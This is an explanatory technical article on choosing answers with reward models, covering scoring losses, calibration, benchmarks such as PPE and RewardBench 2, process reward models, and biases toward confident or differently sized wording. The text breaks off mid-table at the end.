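# Using reward models to pick correct answers: calibration, fluent errors and cost

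## What a reward model is and how it picks an answer

A reward model is a trained model that takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a numerical score, which should reflect how good or correct the answer is. Developers mostly use reward models to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A user can also use the scores without training the language model further, by asking it the same question many times, scoring every answer, and keeping the one with the highest score. How well this works depends on how often the highest-scoring answer is correct.

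The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the choices. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained models to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct.

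### Why sample many answers, and why something must choose

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers. Suppose the model writing the answers, called the generator, gets a certain question right one time in ten. Twenty independent attempts will include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

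Single-sample accuracy is the share of questions the generator gets right in one draw. Coverage, often written as pass@N, is the share it gets right at least once in N draws. For a single question with success rate s, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting a benchmark's average success rate into this formula overstates coverage whenever questions differ in difficulty. For example, if the generator solves half the questions 20% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 10%. The formula then gives about 88% coverage for twenty draws, but the actual coverage is about 49%.

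Even so, coverage can rise a lot with more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Unit tests identified the attempts that worked, so every gain in coverage was a gain in solved issues.

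The same experiment went differently on mathematics word problems, which come with no such tests. On 128 problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached coverage of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used majority voting and reward models to choose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of the coverage at 10,000 samples is probably luck, since a bad solution will sometimes land on the right number. But luck from drawing thousands of samples cannot explain the gap at 100 samples, where coverage was already about twice the accuracy of the selected answers.

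Those generators are old and weak by current standards, but newer work shows the same gap. *ScaleDiag* (2026) covers models that must find the right point to click on a screen. With eight samples, coverage beat the accuracy of a single deterministic answer by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points across four models, while a simple rule that picked the most central of the eight points changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. That rule is not a reward model, so the result is not evidence against reward models, but it does show how much depends on the choice. The choice can affect accuracy only when the eight samples include both right and wrong answers, which happened in 23.1% of cases, pooled over models and questions.

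AI companies have used learned scores to pick answers. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using computation equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to pick among them. The model scored 84.8%, and the gains continued past the point where majority voting stopped helping. Anthropic did not include the method in the product it released on the day of publication.

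### How the model produces a number

A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Such a model turns the text it has read into a long vector of numbers, the hidden representation, and a final layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers take the final layer off and attach a much smaller one with a single output. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the result as

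r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the two together, and u is a vector of learned weights. The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The output is one number, a scalar, and it can be any size, positive or negative.

The usual training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. To learn a number from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how numbers give rise to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The probability that a labeller picks y₁ over y₂ is then

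P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Chess ratings work in the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other. If y₁ is the answer the labeller picked, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the loss rises to 1.31. With a gap of 3 in the right direction, it falls to 0.05. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it has in the wrong order and very little on pairs it already separates well. The procedure is simply logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it.

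The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it. The training data therefore do not determine a zero point, so a raw score of 2 has no meaning on its own, and a 2 on one prompt need not be equivalent to a 2 on another.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a reward model with 6 billion parameters trained on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The loss did not fix the zero point of the scores, so the researchers shifted all scores to make the average for answers written by the labellers 0.

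### Training on correctness instead

When a question has a known answer, developers can skip the comparison and label each answer as correct or incorrect. A model that learns from such labels and gives one score to the whole answer is an outcome reward model. It turns its raw score into a probability p = σ(r), and the loss for one answer is

loss = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)], with c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one.

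Training no longer requires answers to come in pairs. If the model assigns p = 0.9 to an answer, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong. Adding 100 to every score would now greatly increase the loss on wrong answers, because it would push their probabilities towards 1. The level of the score therefore carries information that a Bradley–Terry score lacks, and we can at least try to read it as the chance that the answer is right.

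Researchers use the terminology loosely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reserves "outcome reward model" for models that predict correctness at every token of the answer. In training, each token gets the answer's final label, and users of the model later combine its predictions into one score. The textbook also covers a hybrid that has caused much of the confusion, in which some researchers take a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, label the correct one "chosen", and train with the pairwise loss. This still produces a Bradley–Terry model, which learns to rank answers by correctness, but its scores have no natural zero and are not probabilities of being right.

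The label and the loss are separate decisions. The label probably matters more for someone who wants correct answers, because a pairwise model trained on correctness labels at least has the right target.

An outcome label marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process reward model addresses this weakness by scoring each step of a written solution. Its training data typically label every step as correct, neutral or incorrect. The user has to combine the step scores into one, for instance by taking their mean, or their minimum if a single bad step should make the whole solution count as wrong.

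Reasoning verifiers and exact checkers also judge answers. A reasoning verifier is a language model that writes out a check of the answer before giving a verdict. An exact checker is a program that decides correctness by rule, by comparing the answer with a known one, running unit tests or checking a formal proof. Where an exact checker exists, a reward model is unnecessary. But Bay and Yearick call a perfect, general checker a rare exception, and a wrong program can pass a test suite because the suite contains only a finite number of tests.

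### Why "preferred" and "correct" are different targets

Many reward models learned from human preferences, which can make them unreliable for picking answers to factual or mathematical questions. The InstructGPT researchers told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data. The labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on judgements that put helpfulness first estimates which answer a labeller would find more helpful, which may not be the correct one.

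The mix of prompts also affects what a reward model learns. In the InstructGPT reward-model data, 45.6% of prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 2.6% were closed questions, such as questions about a supplied text. Most of these prompts have no correct answer, so preference is the only sensible label. But that mix gives the model few training examples in which one answer is right and another wrong.

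Labellers also disagree and make mistakes. The InstructGPT training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, however obvious the comparison. Random errors mostly average out over many pairs, but errors in the same direction do not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If enough labellers do this, the reward model will learn to score confident wording higher.

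Preference is still some guide to correctness, because a labeller who can see that an answer is wrong will usually mark it down. On hard questions, the labeller cannot tell whether an answer is wrong, so the preferred answer may not be the correct one. These are also the questions where people most want to draw many samples.

### Six samples, two rules, two answers

Suppose a generator writes six solutions to a word problem whose correct answer is 18. An outcome reward model scores each solution between 0 and 1.

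| Sample | Final answer | Reward score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 18 | 0.58 | yes |
| C | 18 | 0.55 | yes |
| D | 24 | 0.60 | no |
| E | 24 | 0.40 | no |
| F (a polished solution) | 20 | 0.91 | no |

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer among the samples. Here 18 has three votes, 24 has two and 20 has one, so the vote returns 18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not work for essays without changes.

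Best-of-N ignores the votes and returns the sample with the highest reward score. Here that is F, so best-of-six returns 20, which is wrong.

Three of the six samples are correct, so a sample picked at random would be right half the time. Best-of-six does worse, even though coverage on this question is complete. Two samples drawn at random from the six include a correct one 80% of the time, and three do so 95% of the time. But the chance that the top-scored sample is correct falls from 50% with one sample to 47% with two, 35% with three and zero with all six, because each extra draw is another chance to include F.

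The scores are illustrative. If 20 had been the correct answer, best-of-six would have found it and the vote would have missed it. The main reason to use a reward model is that a good one can pick a correct answer that appeared only once. A vote can only return the generator's most common answer, and Bay and Yearick show that when this answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more certain to return it.

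*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) defines a selection method's conversion efficiency as its gain in accuracy over majority vote, divided by the gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy. If majority vote gets 60% of questions right, coverage is 80% and best-of-N gets 65%, the efficiency is 5/20, or a quarter. A reward model that does worse than majority vote has a negative efficiency.

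### Ranking well and being calibrated

Best-of-N needs a reward model that scores correct answers above wrong ones for the same question. The usual measure of this is ranking accuracy, the share of correct–wrong pairs that the model puts in the right order, with a tie counting as half. The six samples form nine such pairs. Sample A scores above D and E, while B and C each score above only E, so the model orders four of the nine pairs correctly, or 44%.

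If every correct answer scored above every wrong one, best-of-N would pick a correct sample whenever one existed, and its accuracy would equal coverage. Otherwise, ranking accuracy can mislead because it averages over pairs. Lowering the scores of D and E to 0.10 raises ranking accuracy to six of nine, but best-of-six still returns 20 because F still has the highest score.

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank answers, and a model can have either without the other. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed rate of correctness, so about 90% of the answers that score about 0.9 should be right. If half the answers to a set of questions are right, a model that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them. A transformation that keeps the scores in the same order can still improve or worsen their calibration. The geometry paper uses one such transformation.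 With its one setting at 2, it halves the log-odds of each score, which lowers F's score from 0.91 to 0.76 and A's from 0.62 to 0.56. The scores now indicate much less confidence, but best-of-six still returns 20.

For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect in use, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure. Badly calibrated scores can be good enough for picking the best of six answers, but not for deciding whether to trust that answer or return none.

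## Testing whether the reward model ranks correct answers above wrong ones

Public benchmarks can help a user decide which reward models to try, but they cannot show how much a reward model will improve the answers in a particular use, because that depends on the generator and the kind of question. The user can measure the improvement directly with questions whose answers are already known.

### Running the test

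The questions should resemble those in real use, and the reward model should not have seen them in training. For each question, the user draws about 32 answers from the generator that will do the real work, with the same prompt and settings. An exact checker marks every answer, and the reward model scores every answer. The samples then give four figures: single-sample accuracy, majority-vote accuracy, best-of-32 accuracy and coverage. The reward model closes some share of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage:

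share of gap closed = (best-of-N − single) / (coverage − single)

Suppose single-sample accuracy is 50%, majority vote gets 62%, best-of-32 gets 64% and coverage is 85%. Best-of-32 gains 14 points out of a possible 35, so it closes 40% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage. Majority vote closes 34% without any reward model, and using the reward model adds only two points to its accuracy. The conversion efficiency described earlier, which starts from majority vote, is therefore 2 points out of 23, or 9%.

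A two-point difference may also be luck. Suppose the two methods differ on 50 of 500 questions, with best-of-32 right on 30 of those and the vote right on 20. The difference is two points, but its standard error is about 1.4 points, which is too large to conclude that the reward model is better. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the difference becomes convincing.

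Questions whose 32 answers are all right or all wrong add nothing to the numerator or denominator of this fraction, so they don't affect the share of the gap closed. They do limit how many percentage points the reward model can add to accuracy. If only one question in ten has both right and wrong answers, even a perfect reward model will raise accuracy by less than ten points.

Ranking accuracy can help explain a poor result. It is best to compute it within each question and then average over questions. Otherwise a question with 16 right and 16 wrong answers contributes 256 pairs, while one with 1 right and 31 wrong contributes only 31.

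### Scores on answers from a single generator

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a public test of this kind, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One part of PPE measures how well a reward model agrees with human preferences, and the other measures how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, using questions on general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), science (GPQA), programming (MBPP-Plus) and following exact instructions (IFEval).

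The researchers took up to 500 questions from each source and drew 32 answers per question from each of four generators: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Each set of 32 comes from a single generator, so the reward model cannot separate right answers from wrong ones by recognising which generator wrote an answer. The wrong answers are mistakes the generators made without being asked to. Programs marked the answers, using a symbolic solver for mathematics so that 7/4 and 1¾ count as the same number.

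Frick and colleagues then dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. This removed easy questions and some lucky guesses, but also questions with one or two correct answers out of 32, where a good reward model has the largest advantage over a vote. The final set has 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers.

Ranking accuracy was measured on five pairs of answers drawn from each question. Each pair had one correct and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked in the right order for five of the reward models.

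| Reward model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores may not reflect what reward models can do now. None reached 60% on the science questions. Size did not reliably predict performance, since the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a lower mean score than a model with 8 billion parameters. On programming, InternLM2-7B-Reward did worse than chance.

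A reward model can have higher ranking accuracy in one subject but higher best-of-N accuracy in another. Athene-RM-70B ordered mathematics pairs better than programming pairs, yet the answers it picked were correct 61% of the time in mathematics and 75% in programming, probably because the generators were better at the programming questions. A crude baseline ordered 31% of programming pairs and half of mathematics pairs correctly, but its picks were correct 57% of the time in programming and 35% in mathematics. Comparing the accuracy of picked answers across subjects is therefore misleading unless one first subtracts single-sample accuracy.

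The best reward model can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Frick and colleagues scored reward models by the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. On answers from Llama-3-8B, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward got 0.66 and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B got 0.58. On answers from Claude 3 Haiku, the order reversed, with 0.56 for Nemotron and 0.65 for OffsetBias.

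More samples sometimes made the choice worse, which is known as over-optimisation. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward reached an average peak of 56.5% across the five subjects but fell to 46.2% with all 32 samples. This drop would not have been visible in a test that only compared pairs of answers.

### One right answer against three wrong ones

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder format than pairs. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If a reward model orders 80% of pairs correctly and its three comparisons are independent, it will put the right answer first 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The comparisons all involve the same right answer, so the actual figure will usually be higher, though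 still below 80%.

About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished ones that people wrote to chatbots. This matters because many reward models were trained on data close to older benchmarks. The answers come from about 20 language models, partly because Malik and colleagues found that reward models give somewhat higher scores to text from the language model they were built from.

The factuality domain has 475 prompts and tests whether a reward model can spot hallucinations and other basic errors. Some of the wrong answers are natural mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged the answers, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the items because the judges disagreed. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to spot than the deliberate ones, so a test that relies on deliberate errors will tend to overstate how well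 a reward model spots mistakes.

The ties domain has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Only the first condition matters for best-of-N, because red and green are equally good answers for the user. The second matters more in training, where scoring red higher for no good reason would teach the language model to say red.

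In June 2025 the highest overall score was 77.2, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge. The best trained reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, was just behind at 76.7. GPT-4.1, also acting as a judge, led on factuality with 82.9, and a reward model that the researchers built from Llama 3.1 70B led on ties with 88.3. Mathematics and following exact instructions were harder, and the best scores among the leading trained reward models were 70.5 for mathematics and 45.0 for exact instructions. Newer models may well have passed all these figures, but the variation between domains is a reason to check the score for the relevant domain rather than the average.

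### How well benchmark scores predict best-of-N results

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on their benchmark predicts how well it picks answers. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. Among the domains, factuality had the highest correlation.

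Other studies are much less encouraging. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models in mathematics and found that scores on existing benchmarks, including the first RewardBench, were only weakly related to results from best-of-N or training. Among the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used in training, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results.

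Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the benchmarks pair right and wrong answers. In the mathematics part of the first RewardBench, people wrote the right solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring human-written or shorter solutions, without checking the mathematics. In best-of-N, one model writes all the candidates, so recognizing human writing doesn't help to pick the correct answer.

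Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by building 16 versions of the mathematics test and measuring how well each version's scores predicted over-optimisation. They defined over-optimisation as the gap between a reward model's own scores and true accuracy as selection became more severe, and measured the fit with r², the share of variation that the test scores account for. When the test compared human solutions with GPT-4's wrong answers, r² was 0.03 for one of their two generators. It rose to 0.82 when they had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions and took wrong answers at random from several models. It reached 0.94 with three right and three wrong answers, all from a variety of models. Rewriting a single answer in three styles worked far less well than collecting three different answers.

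RewardBench 2 has several of the features that worked, including multiple wrong answers from a variety of models, so its higher correlation of 0.87 is unsurprising. But that figure overstates how much the ranking will help a user choosing among the top five models, because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and it is easier to predict which of two models is better when one is very bad. The figure also averages over seven tasks, while Kim and colleagues predicted results in one subject.

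Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different proportion of labels flipped for each. They used each model in turn as the truth and measured how well the other nine matched it. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method), but reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. Because the results measure agreement with another reward model, the experiment tests how errors carry over rather than whether answers are correct.

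A simple model from the same paper helps explain why accuracy is not enough. Suppose a reward score is the true quality of an answer plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with variances σ_q² and σ_n². Selecting for a high score then also selects for lucky noise. The fraction of the gain in score that is a real gain in quality is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_n²).

If the two variances are equal, the reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly and half of the gain is real. Under these assumptions, ranking accuracy would determine the result exactly. Wen and colleagues found outliers from this relationship, which suggests that reward models' errors are not simple noise. At the same ranking accuracy, a few wrong answers with very high scores, like sample F in the earlier example, hurt best-of-N more than small errors across all the answers.

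The experiment also supports matching the test to the task. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. When the total number of answers was fixed, using more answers per prompt generally predicted results better than using more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. Both findings favour the 32-sample test over a large collection of unrelated pairs.

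### Perfect ranking is enough for best-of-N but not for training

Some of the weak correlations concern training, where accuracy matters differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states as a proposition that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, a guarantee that does not extend to a model with 95% ranking accuracy. The proposition depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the differences between them.

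When a reward model is used for training, the size of the gap between rewards matters as well as their order. A reward model that gives every correct answer 0.501 and every wrong answer 0.500 ranks them perfectly, which is all that best-of-N needs. But reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, and here the excess is at most 0.001. Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards across the language model's own answers. This time therefore grows without limit as V approaches zero, even if the ranking is perfect.

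They also showed this in an experiment with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, treating a strong reward model's scores as the truth. They made a second reward model that ranked answers perfectly but gave them very similar scores, and compared it with five ordinary reward models that ordered only 59–66% of pairs of Pythia's answers correctly. Even with all the rewards on a common scale, the language model improved more slowly when trained with the perfect ranker than with the ordinary models. This result holds only for a limited amount of training, because an inaccurate reward model can eventually make the language model worse.

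Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, but high-scoring reward models built from a different starting model often gave poor results. How well a reward model works in training is therefore weak evidence of how well it picks answers, and one that gives poor results in training may still work well for best-of-N.

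### Process reward models and the steps they miss

The best early evidence for reward models came from scoring solutions step by step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from a generator derived from GPT-4. Majority vote solved 69.6% of the problems. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 72.4% with an outcome reward model and 78.2% with a process reward model trained on people's labels of individual steps (the PRM800K dataset). The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. But the process reward model's lead of 8.6 points over voting on the same samples explains much of the later interest in such models.

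Later studies tested whether these models can find wrong steps. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a confident false statement. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. The best open process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2, the average for such models was 57.7, and people scored 83.8.

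The breakdown suggests that the models accept too many wrong steps. The open process reward models averaged 95.3 in the category of alternative correct solutions, which contain no wrong steps, but their averages ranged from 50.5 to 64.2 in the eight categories with errors. Two of those eight concern redundant or circular steps. Low scores for redundancy matter less to someone who only wants the right answer, because redundancy does not make an answer wrong. However, the averages for contradictions and false statements were not much better.

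Overall accuracy can hide this weakness, because wrong steps are rare. PRMBench solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. A process reward model that accepts 95% of correct steps and catches 31% of wrong ones would judge 85% of all steps correctly, but approving every step would score 84%. Song and colleagues therefore base their score on F1 for errors, which combines the share of wrong steps that a model catches with the share of steps it flags that are actually wrong.

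The mistakes also add up over a solution. If this model's errors on different steps were independent, a correct 13-step solution would get through with no step flagged 51% of the time, and a 13-step solution with two wrong steps would do so 27% of the time. That difference helps somewhat in telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but with many flawed samples to choose from, some are likely to have no steps flagged.

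A plausible cause is an excess of correct steps in the training labels. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, so if nine training steps in ten are correct, a step the model cannot judge will get a probability of about 0.9 of being correct. That probability falls below 0.5 only if the evidence in the step favours "wrong" by more than nine to one. If the evidence of an error is moderate, say four to one, the step will still get about 0.69.

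This problem depends partly on the choice of threshold. A user who flags every step scored below 0.8 instead of 0.5 will catch more errors but also get more false alarms. Best-of-N doesn't use a threshold, and if the imbalance raised the log-odds of every step by the same amount, ranking solutions by their lowest step score would give the same order. The imbalance does more lasting harm if the model saw too few errors in training to learn to recognise them. Changing the threshold cannot fix that, and the model will close only a small share of the gap in the 32-sample test.

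## Testing whether fluent or confident wording earns reward for wrong answers

The 32-sample test shows how often a reward model picks a wrong answer when a right one was available, but not why. Often the wrong answer was worded better, like the polished sample F in the earlier example. A user can check for this by editing answers and scoring them again.

### Changing the wording or the content, but not both

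A paired edit changes one property of an answer and keeps everything else the same. The difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions measures the effect of that property. Suppose the question asks for the average speed of a train that covers 150 km in 2.5 hours.

| What changes | Original answer | Edited answer | Desired effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60, so the speed is 60 km/h. | I'm not certain, but 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60, so the speed is probably 60 km/h. | Little or none |
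| Content | 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60, so the speed is 60 km/h. | 150 ÷ 2.5 = 65, so the speed is 65 km/h. | A large fall |

Raw scores have no fixed scale, so the useful figure is the effect of the hedge relative to the effect of the error. If the hedge lowers the score by 1.5 and the arithmetic error lowers it by 1.0, the wrong answer scores 0.5 higher than the hedged right answer, and best-of-N returns it. If the hedge lowers the score by only 0.2, the right answer scores 0.8 higher and is returned instead.

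A reward model's preference for certain wording affects which answer it selects only when the candidates differ in that wording. If all 32 samples sound equally confident, a bonus for confidence raises every score by about the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The bonus does the most harm when the generator hedges its right answers and states its wrong ones confidently. It can help if the generator mostly hedges when it is wrong. The best test edits therefore resemble the real differences between the generator's samples.

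Researchers usually have a language model make the edits, but the model can also fix grammar or change the tone as it rewrites. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrite twice, first to add the feature under test and then to remove it. They compare the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting are likely to be present in both.

### Direct wrong answers often beat hedged right ones

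In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The others were an 8-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues built from Llama 3.1, and DeBERTa, a model from 2023. The researchers took questions from four datasets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

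The researchers put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and stated others directly. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should order the four kinds of answer like this:

r(right, direct) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

Hedging makes a right answer slightly less useful, but it gives readers some warning when the answer is wrong. Best-of-N only needs the reward model to score every right answer above every wrong one, hedged or not.

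All five models often failed to meet that requirement. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, ranking accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time.

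The type of question made a large difference. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, the model from Malik and colleagues scored the hedged right answer higher 77.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% on the mathematics questions. The test used one fixed phrase in single-sentence answers. A hedge in a long solution makes up much less of the text, so its effect there is probably smaller.

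Including a user's guess in the prompt can also change which answer wins. Fein and colleagues added a guess to questions that each reward model had ranked correctly without it. When the guess was wrong, the answer that agreed with it won 24% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model, the lowest rate, and 63% with DeBERTa, the highest. It is therefore safer for people using best-of-N to keep their own guess out of the prompt that the reward model reads.

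### Newer models can penalise length too much

Older reward models are known to give long answers higher scores. To test newer ones, Fein and colleagues collected a right solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words) to each GSM8K problem. They then had a language model expand the right solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the right solution scored above the wrong one. The last column shows the result after a repair described below.

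| Reward model | Concise right solution | Wordy right solution | Wordy, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% score reflects a bias toward long text. The four newer models are biased toward short text and lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long text, and apparently overcorrected.

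The small model that expanded the solutions may have added mistakes, which could explain some of the loss. The newer models also do not penalise length everywhere. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, their scores still tended to rise with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, although longer answers there may be better. A user cannot tell the direction of the bias from a model's age and has to test it on the relevant kind of question.

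### A stated confidence level can reverse the ranking

Some generators end an answer with a confidence score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the effect of these scores using about 3,000 preference pairs from the first RewardBench. They added a random score from 7 to 10 to some answers and from 0 to 3 to others, with a prompt explaining the scale.

The reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs when neither answer included a confidence score. This fell to 41% when the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score. Between two copies of the same rejected answer, the one with a high confidence score won 87% of the time. A rejected answer is one that the benchmark marks as worse, and it may not contain a factual error.

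The effect was weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model whose own probabilities can serve as reward scores. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 64% in the same test. The simplest protection for best-of-N is to delete the confidence statement before scoring. Leng and colleagues do this in one of their training methods, then adjust the reward separately.

### Process reward models and the claim that they detect fluency

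A process reward model scores each step, so it should depend less on the overall impression an answer makes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* with a benchmark called PRM-BiasBench. They had GPT-4o edit written solutions to mathematics problems in eight ways. Four kinds of edit kept the reasoning intact, and the other four damaged the solution or its match with the question. The table shows the average change in score for six of the eight, on a scale from 0 to 1.

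| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words to the steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
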